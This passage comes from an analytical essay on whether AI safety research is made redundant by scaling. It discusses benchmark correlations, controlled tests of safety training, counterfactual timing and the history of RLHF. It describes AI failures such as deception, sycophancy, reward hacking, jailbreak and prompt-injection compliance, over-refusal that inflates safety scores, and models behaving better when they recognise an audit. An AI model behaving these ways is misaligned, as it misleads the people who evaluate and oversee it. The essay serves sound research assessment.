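All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The 70% figure is plausible for a technique that helps every model equally or helps stronger models more, because either pattern can leave a high correlation. A figure of 30% would suit a technique that developers use to bring every model up to the same target, because that tends to remove the correlation.

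How strongly a high correlation supports redundancy depends only on the ratio between its probability if the research was redundant and its probability if the research was necessary. The ratio is about 1.3 when those probabilities are 90% and 70%, and 3 when they are 90% and 30%. If they are equal, the correlation shouldn't change anyone's mind. An argument for redundancy therefore needs observations that would be surprising if the research had been necessary.

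### Observations that make redundancy more likely

One such observation is a similar correlation among base models, which post-training cannot have caused. On ANLI, the correlation is 74.5% among base models and 81.5% among chat models. On Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes, it is 85.9% among base models and 75.6% among chat models.

In the example that reached 56%, suppose this second observation is three times as likely if the research was redundant as if it was not. The probability of redundancy then rises to 79%. Most of the chat models are tuned versions of models in the base panel, so the two correlations are not independent, and the factor of three has to take the first observation into account. The argument for redundancy also holds only if the base models score about as high as the chat models, which a rank correlation does not measure.

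A high correlation within one model family trained by one recipe would help show redundancy, because differences in effort between developers could not explain it. But if every model in the family had the same refusal training, the correlation might still depend on that training. Testing the same family before and after post-training would address both problems. Ren and colleagues tested all eight sizes of Qwen1.5 at both stages, but they report correlations only for whole panels of models. With only eight models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

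Models whose developers did no safety work would be more informative still, because they come closest to showing what happens without the research. If they scored as well as equally capable models from careful developers, the case for redundancy would be strong. Such models are hard to identify, because a developer that never wrote a refusal example may still have trained on another company's model outputs and so copied some of that company's safety training. The available evidence on avoiding blackmail and leaks leans against redundancy, since Wang and colleagues found that equally capable models from different developers scored very differently.

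The content of a benchmark matters too. If a test clearly measures knowledge or reading, developers have a strong commercial reason to improve on it and will probably do so without a safety team. BBQ, a test of stereotyping, has a version in which each question comes with enough information to answer it. This version, included for comparison with the ambiguous questions, mostly requires careful reading. Its correlation with capability is 83.6% among base models and 76.8% among chat models. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting this version as a safety metric.

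*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* supports the same conclusion. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result companies report in recent model releases. Work aimed at raising that score may well be redundant. That conclusion doesn't extend to bias research in general, because the score seems to miss much of what that research covers.

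Ren and colleagues also compare the altered language questions in AdvGLUE with the originals. The correlation with capability is 65.5% for the altered questions and 61.7% for the originals, so the alterations barely changed it. This kind of comparison helps separate the safety element of a benchmark from the underlying skill. But it uses only the models' ranks, so it would not show a 20-point drop in every model's score.

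### Benchmarks for diagnosis

A high correlation suggests wasted effort only if researchers are trying to raise the score. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to optimise, from "diagnostic" benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. Its analysis concerns hill-climbing benchmarks.

A test of whether a model knows enough to help someone build a weapon should follow capability closely, because otherwise it would be a poor warning. In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues say such measurements remain valuable even when they correlate strongly with scale, because they can help predict which risks will grow.

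The same benchmark can have both uses. WMDP is a diagnostic test of hazardous knowledge, but researchers also use it to check whether unlearning has worked. Its strong negative correlation with capability is not evidence against unlearning research.

GPQA, a less obvious case, was designed to provide questions hard enough for experiments on scalable oversight. Its high correlation with capability shows that more capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but an oversight experiment needs to measure how often the people supervising a model reach the right answer. Some oversight methods may be repackaged capability work, but that criticism has to rest on what the methods do.

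### Why a low correlation doesn't make research valuable

A low correlation does not prove that research on a problem is worthwhile. Ren and colleagues favour work on benchmarks with low correlations, but they warn that a low correlation may come from a flawed dataset, such as one with too little data to detect small changes.

A small benchmark can hide a strong relationship. Suppose that models' true refusal rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and have a correlation of 0.8 with capability. If a benchmark has 100 items and chance affects each answer independently, random error adds a standard deviation of about 5 points to the scores. Only 6.25/(6.25 + 25), or 20%, of the variance in scores then reflects real differences between models. The expected correlation falls to

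0.8 × √0.2 = 0.36,

which is below the 40% threshold for a low correlation. With 2,500 items, the random error would be about 1 point and the expected correlation 0.74. The models and their behaviour are the same in both cases.

Scores can also be too similar because a benchmark is too easy. Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement. Its correlation with capability among base models is only 25.8%, but researchers have little left to improve.

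The scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour, which is a worse problem. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, R-Judge specificity barely correlates with MMLU, so a researcher looking for problems that scaling won't solve might choose it. But specificity is calculated only from the safe records, so a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score and miss every dangerous action. Training a monitor to do well on this metric alone could make the monitor useless.

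Automated scoring adds its own errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines safety tests of language models with up to a few billion parameters. It reports that automated scoring is biased by surface features related to capability, and that reasonable changes to the scoring make the overall rankings unstable. Such a bias could raise or lower a benchmark's correlation with capability. A benchmark this unreliable is likely to show a low correlation whether or not scaling is solving the problem, so a low correlation is weak evidence either way.

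A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Scores on a benchmark that measures this potential for harm will get worse with scale. This decline shows that the danger is growing, but not that any particular research project will reduce it.

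Even with a valid and precise benchmark, a low correlation shows at most that capability gains are not currently solving the problem. The problem may be unimportant, or nobody may have a promising way to work on it. Scaling may also solve it later. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models, such as those it was designed to fool, but among the newer chat models they tested, it correlates with capability about as strongly as TruthfulQA does.

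## Experiments that vary the safety technique

Researchers can estimate the technique effect, Y(1) − Y(0), by training one copy of a model with the technique and another without it, because the copies have the same developer, size and earlier training.

### One model, with and without the technique

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies this design to fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of data misbehaves on unrelated prompts. The paper compares each fine-tuned model with the instruction-tuned model it started from, so any misbehaviour that was already there cancels out. It also reports how the fine-tuning changed capability and refusals. Tests of safety techniques need the same two checks, because a technique can raise a safety score by making the model worse at everything or by making it refuse harmless requests.

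The paper gives both versions of a model identical prompts, which also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model answers 200 harmful requests before and after safety training. Thirty answers change from unsafe to safe and ten change the other way, so the score rises from 50% to 60%. Only the 40 changed answers contribute to the error, and the standard error of the gain is

√(40 − 20²/200) / 200 = 3.1 points.

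The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. If each test used a different set of 200 requests, it would run from about 0 to 20 points. Neither interval accounts for random variation in training, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

### The choice of control

The result can depend heavily on what, if anything, the comparison copy of the model gets in place of the technique. For example, a base model might score 20 on a safety benchmark, 55 after the developer's ordinary tuning, and 70 after tuning with a new technique. The new technique's gain is 50 points if the comparison copy gets no tuning and 15 if it gets the ordinary tuning. Only the 15-point gain bears on whether the research behind the technique was redundant, because the developer would have done the ordinary tuning anyway.

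In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compare their results with both kinds of control. In this study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI agents devise safety training methods, test them and try to improve on the results. One agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The researchers scored the model with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model holds conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The agent's best method closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's usual training.

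The method scored 65 percentage points better than the early version and 7 points worse than the released model, which represents ordinary practice. It may still be useful because it used only about 2,400 training examples, while Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers. But the comparison with the released model favours the method, since the agent was optimising for this particular audit of ten failures and Anthropic had wider aims in training. The early version had also received some alignment training, so it isn't a baseline without safety work.

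Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, used different controls to test an agent that fine-tunes models to fix safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias. They report that the agent did better than other models and non-adaptive baselines, which don't adjust their approach as they go. The non-adaptive baselines are a stricter control than an untouched model because they are a simpler way of doing the same job. The comparison with other models is harder to interpret because it reintroduces the differences between models that a controlled experiment is meant to remove.

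Researchers can also remove one part of a technique and keep the rest, which is called an ablation. Chen and colleagues did this for sycophancy on Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, by restricting the training methods that the agents could use:

| Methods allowed | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Plain supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Plain supervised fine-tuning, any data | 4.5% |
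| The same, plus a term that compares the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary practice. The best unrestricted method beat it by 20 to 22 percentage points, so most of that method's 26.4-point gain remains under the stricter control. The added term accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the second row and the last. However, each row comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues compared these methods only on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve.

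### Doses and model sizes

A with-and-without comparison on one model doesn't show how the effect changes as models grow. For that, researchers need at least two sizes of model, each with and without the technique. With invented scores:

| | Without the technique | With the technique | Gain from the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Large model | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Gain from size | 10 | 30 | |

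If developers use the technique on every model they release, outsiders see only the middle column of scores, which rises by 30 points with size. Size alone accounts for 10 of those points. The other 20 appear only when the model is large and has also had the technique. In a regression,

S = a + bC + dT + hCT,

where C is 0 for the small model and 1 for the large one, and T is 1 with the technique and 0 without it. Here b is 10, the fixed gain d is 20, and h, the extra gain for the large model, is also 20. A technique that helps every model equally has an h of 0. A panel of models that all had the technique reveals only b + h.

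The value of h depends on how researchers measure the gain. If a small model improves from 20 to 60 and a large one from 60 to 80, the small model gains twice as many points, but both close half of the gap to 100. The raw scores are therefore worth reporting.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied model size and adversarial training independently. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models to classify text, for example as spam or not, then attacked them by adding text designed to cause a wrong answer. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a lack of capability would not look like a lack of robustness. On some tasks, accuracy before the attack also differed little between model sizes.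 On spam, it was at least 98% for the smallest Pythia model and 99% for the largest.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. An attack on film review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, model size made no visible difference.

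The researchers then trained the models on attacked examples in rounds of 1,000, so they could compare amounts of training as well as model sizes. Larger models became more robust than smaller ones after the same number of examples, but smaller models were more robust after the same amount of training compute, presumably because they need less compute to train on each example. So whether the technique helps larger models more depends on whether the amount of training is measured in examples or in compute.

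Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, using only requests that each model had refused before the attack. Robustness rose steadily with size. They think this is because the developer had already given these models safety training and larger models learn more from each example. If they are right, safety training helped create the correlation between size and robustness. But they had no versions of these chat models without the safety training, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

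Adversarial training also helped against new kinds of attack, often more so in larger models. But when attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often at every model size tested, although the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. The main results are unlikely to have been affected by models recognising that they were being tested, since the classifiers only choose between two labels.

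Another way to vary capability without changing the developer is to use checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and varied the amount of fine-tuning data for the smallest ones. The paper measured capabilities, but the same design could test whether later checkpoints gain more from the same safety training. Differences in safety budgets between companies could not explain the result.

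### Equal training before comparison

Sometimes researchers want to compare models whose developers trained them in different and partly secret ways. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same additional training on the relevant task before testing it. The paper demonstrates this on capability benchmarks, for which some developers prepare their models much more than others, for instance by including question-and-answer data in pretraining.

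The researchers tested 56 base models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a test of maths problems. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

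The newer models' lead disappeared, which suggests that they had mostly been better prepared for the tests. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data and kept the originals as a control group. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' initial lead. The researchers then trained both the copies and the originals further on the task data, which reduced the difference between them to 0.6 points.

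This also matters for Ren and colleagues' capabilities score, because MMLU and GSM8K are two of its 12 benchmarks. Before the equal training, Qwen1.5 models looked much better than Llama 2 models at the same compute, but afterwards neither family looked better than the other. Both families are in the *Safetywashing* panel, so part of the difference between their capabilities scores may come from preparation for the tests. Developers' training choices can therefore affect a model's capabilities score as well as its safety score.

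Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning, which shows the effect of different doses on MMLU:

| Training examples | Pretraining compute at which scores start to exceed guessing | Share of variation in scores explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

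The last column comes from fitting a straight line to scores and the logarithm of compute. Giving every model the same training raised this figure from 63% to 95%, which corresponds to a rise in the correlation from about 0.79 to 0.97, so scores followed scale more closely. But many of the smaller models would still have been guessing without the training, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the last row alone that scale is nearly all that matters.

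The middle column can be used to express a technique's effect in terms of scale. With training on 64,000 examples, models needed about 23 times less compute to beat guessing. A similar figure for a safety technique would show how much developers would have to scale up their models to get the same result without it, which bears directly on whether the technique was redundant. If even the largest models without the technique did not match that result, scaling could not have replaced it within the range tested.

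Researchers could also test the objection about developer effort by training all the base models in a panel on the same refusal data and recalculating the correlation with capability. If the correlation stayed high, differences in refusal training between developers could not explain it. To test redundancy as well, they would need copies of the models that got ordinary instruction tuning with no refusal examples.

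### When a metric tracks capability

A benchmark can correlate almost perfectly with capability across models and still detect the effect of a technique on one model. For example, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which researchers use to study calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, yet it can detect better calibration in a single model.

The reason is that the score combines two quantities. Let c be the model's confidence in an answer, and p(c) the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. Then

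Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c)).

The first average is the calibration error. The other is called the refinement term, and it is small when the model is nearly always right. Lower is better for both. For three invented cases in which a model has the same confidence in every answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
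|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Small, after calibration | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Large | 80% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The large model is as overconfident as the original small model, but it has a better Brier score than even the perfectly calibrated small model because it gets more answers right. We therefore learn little about calibration by comparing the large model's Brier score with a small model's. The two small models, by contrast, have the same accuracy and refinement term, so the whole improvement from 0.25 to 0.21 comes from better calibration.

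The comparison is harder when the technique also changes capability, even on a single model. Reporting the Brier score's two terms separately solves this, but most safety benchmarks have no formula for splitting the score.

Ren and colleagues consider the norm of keeping the model fixed too weak to rely on, though they mention that it is common in research on detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. They prefer to build the control into the metric, for example by reporting only the calibration error.

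### Gains outside the training tests

Even when the model is held constant, a higher score may not mean safer behaviour, because training can teach a model to do well on one test. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues helps with this problem because they measured the gains in several ways. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, each on an open chat model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The baseline is the released chat model, so it already includes the developer's ordinary tuning.

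The best methods closed 67% of the gap to a perfect score for jailbreaks. Results ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. These figures are probably somewhat high. The winning method for each failure was the best of roughly 150, so it won partly by luck. The researchers also chose models with a lot of room to improve, and a model that already behaved well would have gained less.

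Chen and colleagues held capability only roughly constant. They rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, a test of following instructions. With their sample sizes, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues describe general capability as preserved in the paper's abstract and, more accurately, as "largely" preserved on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

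Higher capability is therefore unlikely to explain the safety gains, but lower capability could explain part of them. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the model reads, were among the five cases with the largest drops. A model that becomes worse at following instructions in general may also follow fewer harmful ones. The paper does not separate this effect from a specific improvement in safety.

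The gains carried over to other tests. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and those models improved too. In four of the ten cases, however, the larger model came from a different family, which makes this a weaker test of the effect of size. In the Petri audits, the trained models were safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

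Improving several benchmarks at once seems to have been important. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of its gap. The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on a second benchmark, but it barely changed the model's score on a third and made the model worse on a fourth. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Each team's winning method changed the average score on unseen refusal benchmarks by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

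A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean a better audit score. For deception, the original model had an audit score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. The lowest-ranked method slightly raised scores on the training benchmarks but worsened the audit score to 8.1.

A model can score higher on safety benchmarks simply by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in the jailbreak trial by rejecting methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. A method that failed the refusal check also scored highest when agents tried to fix ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. Its combined safety score was 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best acceptable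 method. Choosing methods by safety score alone would have led to the wrong choice in both cases.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. For GLM-4-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model show more signs of knowing it was being audited. The average audit score still improved from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B. But this check depends on what a model writes, so it would miss a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do before releasing a model.

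## Whether the technique would have arrived anyway

Even when experiments show that a technique works, the value of the research that produced it depends on how much later another team or a commercial developer would have found the technique.

### Value as time gained

Suppose a safety technique is worth 10 units of benefit a year, and a research project brings it forward by 18 months. The project is worth 10 × 1.5 = 15 units. If people use the technique for 30 years, they get 300 units from it, but 285 of those would have come without the project. The researchers could also have spent their time on something else, so

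counterfactual value = annual benefit × years gained − value of the researchers' next-best work.

If their next-best work was worth 6 units, choosing this project gained the world 9.

As Haggstrom explains in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. Bostrom thinks a small gain in time is most likely to be very valuable when people use the discovery at once, or when important and urgent further work depends on it.

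This matters for safety techniques because their annual benefit may grow as models become more capable. The project gets credit only for the 18 months it gained. If models in that period are too weak to do much harm, the technique might be worth 2 units a year then, so the project would be worth 3 units however important the technique became later.

The length of the delay is also uncertain, so we need its expected value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another team would have taken six months to find the technique and a 20% chance that it would have taken five years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years. At 10 units per year, that is worth 14 units, 10 of which come from the less likely case. The research can therefore be valuable even if the technique would probably have arrived soon without it.

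In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work on a problem brings its solution forward by less when the problem already attracts more resources. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work and other people spend R dollars a year on it, an extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R years. By the same reasoning, five extra researcher-years bring it forward by about 18 days if other teams put in 100 researcher-years annually, and by six months if they put in ten. Cotton-Barratt counts a second benefit, which is that an earlier solution frees the other teams to work on something else.

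His model assumes that other funders don't react. He notes that good early results may instead draw more money to a problem or persuade other funders that they can leave it alone.

A commenter on *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* argues that an idea's total impact usually matters more than its counterfactual value. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to use a technique, who gets the full benefit whoever invented it, but calling research redundant is a claim about its counterfactual value.

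### One paper or the whole field

Haggstrom noticed an odd consequence of Bostrom's definition. Two teams of mathematicians announced proofs of a problem called Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Assume that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either team the proof would have taken another ten years. (Haggstrom calls the first assumption almost true, the second plainly false and the third pure speculation.) If a proof is worth 10 units a year, the results are:

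| Work that we imagine away | Delay | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| The first team's | None | 0 |
| The second team's | None | 0 |
| Both teams' | 10 years | 100 |

The result was overdetermined, meaning that either team's work was enough to produce it, so neither team's work was necessary. But if neither team had done the work, mathematicians would have waited a decade for the result. Valuing each team's work by what would have been lost without it alone gives zero for each, and the sum of those values leaves out the decade that the two teams together saved.

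*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* notes that near-simultaneous discoveries are common in the history of science, so this problem is not confined to one conjecture. Even if every safety paper was individually redundant because another team was close behind, the field as a whole might not have been. Testing whether it was requires estimating what commercial developers and other academics would have produced if nobody had done research for the sake of safety. Likewise, showing that the field was valuable would not show that one more paper in it adds much.

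### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Learning from human feedback is an unusually well-documented case, partly because one of its inventors has argued in public with critics about what would have happened without it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score they were supposed to maximise. People compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways that this model rated highly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour.

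The method had predecessors. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes it as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning. Five years later, it was part of a mass-market product:

| Date | Step | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Paper on games and simulated robots | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| 2019 | First results with language models | A team at OpenAI that Geoffrey Irving had started |
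| September 2020 | Better results, on summarising text | The same team, by then under Paul Christiano |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions | A group at OpenAI under Ryan Lowe, which grew out of that team |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI |

The 2017 paper gives two aims: communicating complex goals to AI systems and making human oversight efficient enough to be practical. Either could equally motivate ordinary capabilities research. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) gives a motive more specific to safety. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to break down once people could no longer judge what an AI system was doing, and he wanted a working version so that researchers could study that failure and look for remedies.

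He also reports that an early trial with language models in 2017 did not look good enough to expand. This affects how much time the research gained. Suppose language models became good enough for the method in 2020, and a rival would otherwise have invented it in 2021. The 2017 paper would then have gained one year of use, not four.

The dispute over Christiano's post involves three separate claims: that the method would have come soon anyway, that it sped up commercial AI, and that it helped later safety research.

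### Whether it would have come soon anyway

Christiano has no doubt that someone else would have developed the method. He thinks his team did so before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. His main example is John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano expects he would have built this method or something equally good. If developers had never adopted the method, Christiano thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder ones worked just as well.

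His main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* answered that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up the method, leaving aside Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens the point. DeepMind did present Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was one of Sparrow's authors, so Sparrow is not independent evidence either.

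The critic also rejected the example of Schulman, arguing that he too cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano and the critic disagree partly about whose work to exclude when asking what would have happened anyway. Christiano excludes his own group's work but not Schulman's, while the critic wants evidence from people with no connection to the safety community. The critic's comparison is the relevant one for the claim that safety research as a whole was redundant.

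Even so, the lack of teams that invented the method independently is only moderate evidence that it would not have arrived anyway. After 2017 nobody needed to invent it again, because OpenAI and DeepMind had published it. The slow uptake suggests that companies saw little commercial reason to use it before ChatGPT, but once they saw one, they might have developed it quickly.

Another way to judge is by how good the alternatives were. In 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-002, tuned by supervised learning on good examples, and then text-davinci-003, tuned with full reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the pretraining data.

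The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning added little to simpler uses of human ratings, but it doesn't show what developers would have done without any research on human feedback. The good examples used to train text-davinci-002 included outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, so the model had already learned from human feedback in a broad sense. One commenter noted that some people use the term for any training on human ratings, and others only for reinforcement learning against a model of those ratings. The broad idea is also simpler, so it probably had a better chance of being developed anyway.

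The critic's best example came a few weeks later, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began to behave aggressively towards users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft used only supervised tuning, and the critic cited this to argue that the next-best method had produced a chatbot too erratic to sell. Someone else replied that Microsoft had done the tuning badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Sydney also had access to web search, which users exploited to manipulate it. Sydney is weak evidence about human feedback, because its training method is a guess and there are at least two other explanations for how it behaved.

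Some version of the method would probably have arrived anyway, but neither side has evidence to show whether the delay would have been closer to six months or three years. The timing model depends on the length of that delay, and the estimate used here is a judgement.

### Whether it sped up commercial AI

The critic's second claim is that human feedback made AI products profitable sooner and so shortened the time available for safety work. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. As support, the critic cited a UBS estimate, reported by Reuters, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch.

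The number of users doesn't establish why ChatGPT was popular. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, easy access and the better underlying model, which many people were trying for the first time, than to human feedback. He thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. One commenter disagreed, having found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better on the day of its release. Such impressions can't separate the effect of human feedback from the effects of everything else OpenAI had changed.

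The two sides' estimates of the effect were closer than their first exchange suggested. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI (artificial general intelligence) by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, mainly because the critic thought the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. Another commenter thought the investment total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a much larger share. None of these figures comes from a tested model, and all of them concern the release of ChatGPT, of which human feedback was one part.

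The first two claims are also in tension. If the method would have arrived a month later anyway, it can't have sped up commercial AI by much more than a month. Another commenter argued to Christiano that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently still has effects, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit.

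The timing model supports his reply. Suppose the method brings 10 units of safety benefit a year and 4 units of harm from faster commercialisation. If the research brought the method forward by 18 months, it produced 15 units of benefit and 6 of harm. If it brought the method forward by one month, it produced about 0.8 and 0.3. Gaining less time makes the research less important without making it harmful. The research is neutral only if it gained no time or if the benefit and harm cancel out.

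### Whether it helped later safety research

Christiano defends the work mostly for what it made possible. More ambitious proposals for supervising AI systems, such as debate, in which two systems argue and a person judges between them, need the same methods for learning from scarce human judgements. He says it was hard to interest people in machine learning in the deeper flaws of this approach when few of them believed it could work in practice, and that a working version made those flaws a practical problem.

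Later publications fit this account. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, is about improving human feedback, including work on debate and on using AI models to supply some of the feedback. So the 2017 method led to a large body of research. We can't tell from this count how much of that research would have appeared anyway, or whether it made models safer.

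Christiano himself gives a good argument against the value of the head start. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100. Researchers could perhaps have left human feedback to others and spent those years on ideas that work with small models. In the timing model, this makes each year gained less valuable and their next-best work more valuable.

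Some critics also think that the method harms later research by hiding bad behaviour that would otherwise prompt deeper fixes. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models without this training, and that without it developers would cover up the same problems with cruder tricks. His first point is easy to accept if researchers have access to the untuned model. The second is another claim about what would have happened without the method, and he offers no direct evidence for it.

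### What companies would research without outsiders

If commercial developers would have invented training on human feedback for their own reasons, they may do the same for other safety techniques. Delaney and colleagues identify three incentives for companies to do safety research. It can protect their reputation, help them comply with regulation, and make their products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three to some degree, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people.

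Other topics offer companies less. Four areas (human feedback, interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations) account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues name three topics with few or no papers on which they don't expect company incentives to grow much:

| Topic | What it involves | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs about their behaviour | 2 |
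| Model organisms of misalignment | Creating small examples of deception and similar behaviour to test remedies on | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |

Outside research on these topics is less likely to be redundant, though that doesn't make it promising. The count is also rough, because it leaves out unpublished work and, as a commenter on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* estimated, about half of Google DeepMind's output in one area of interpretability. It ends in July 2024, and the incentives may have changed since.

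Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. They report that only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability, which they call severe neglect. But the figure for universities is only 6%. Companies' incentives therefore can't fully explain the neglect, and outsiders don't necessarily take up the topics that companies avoid.

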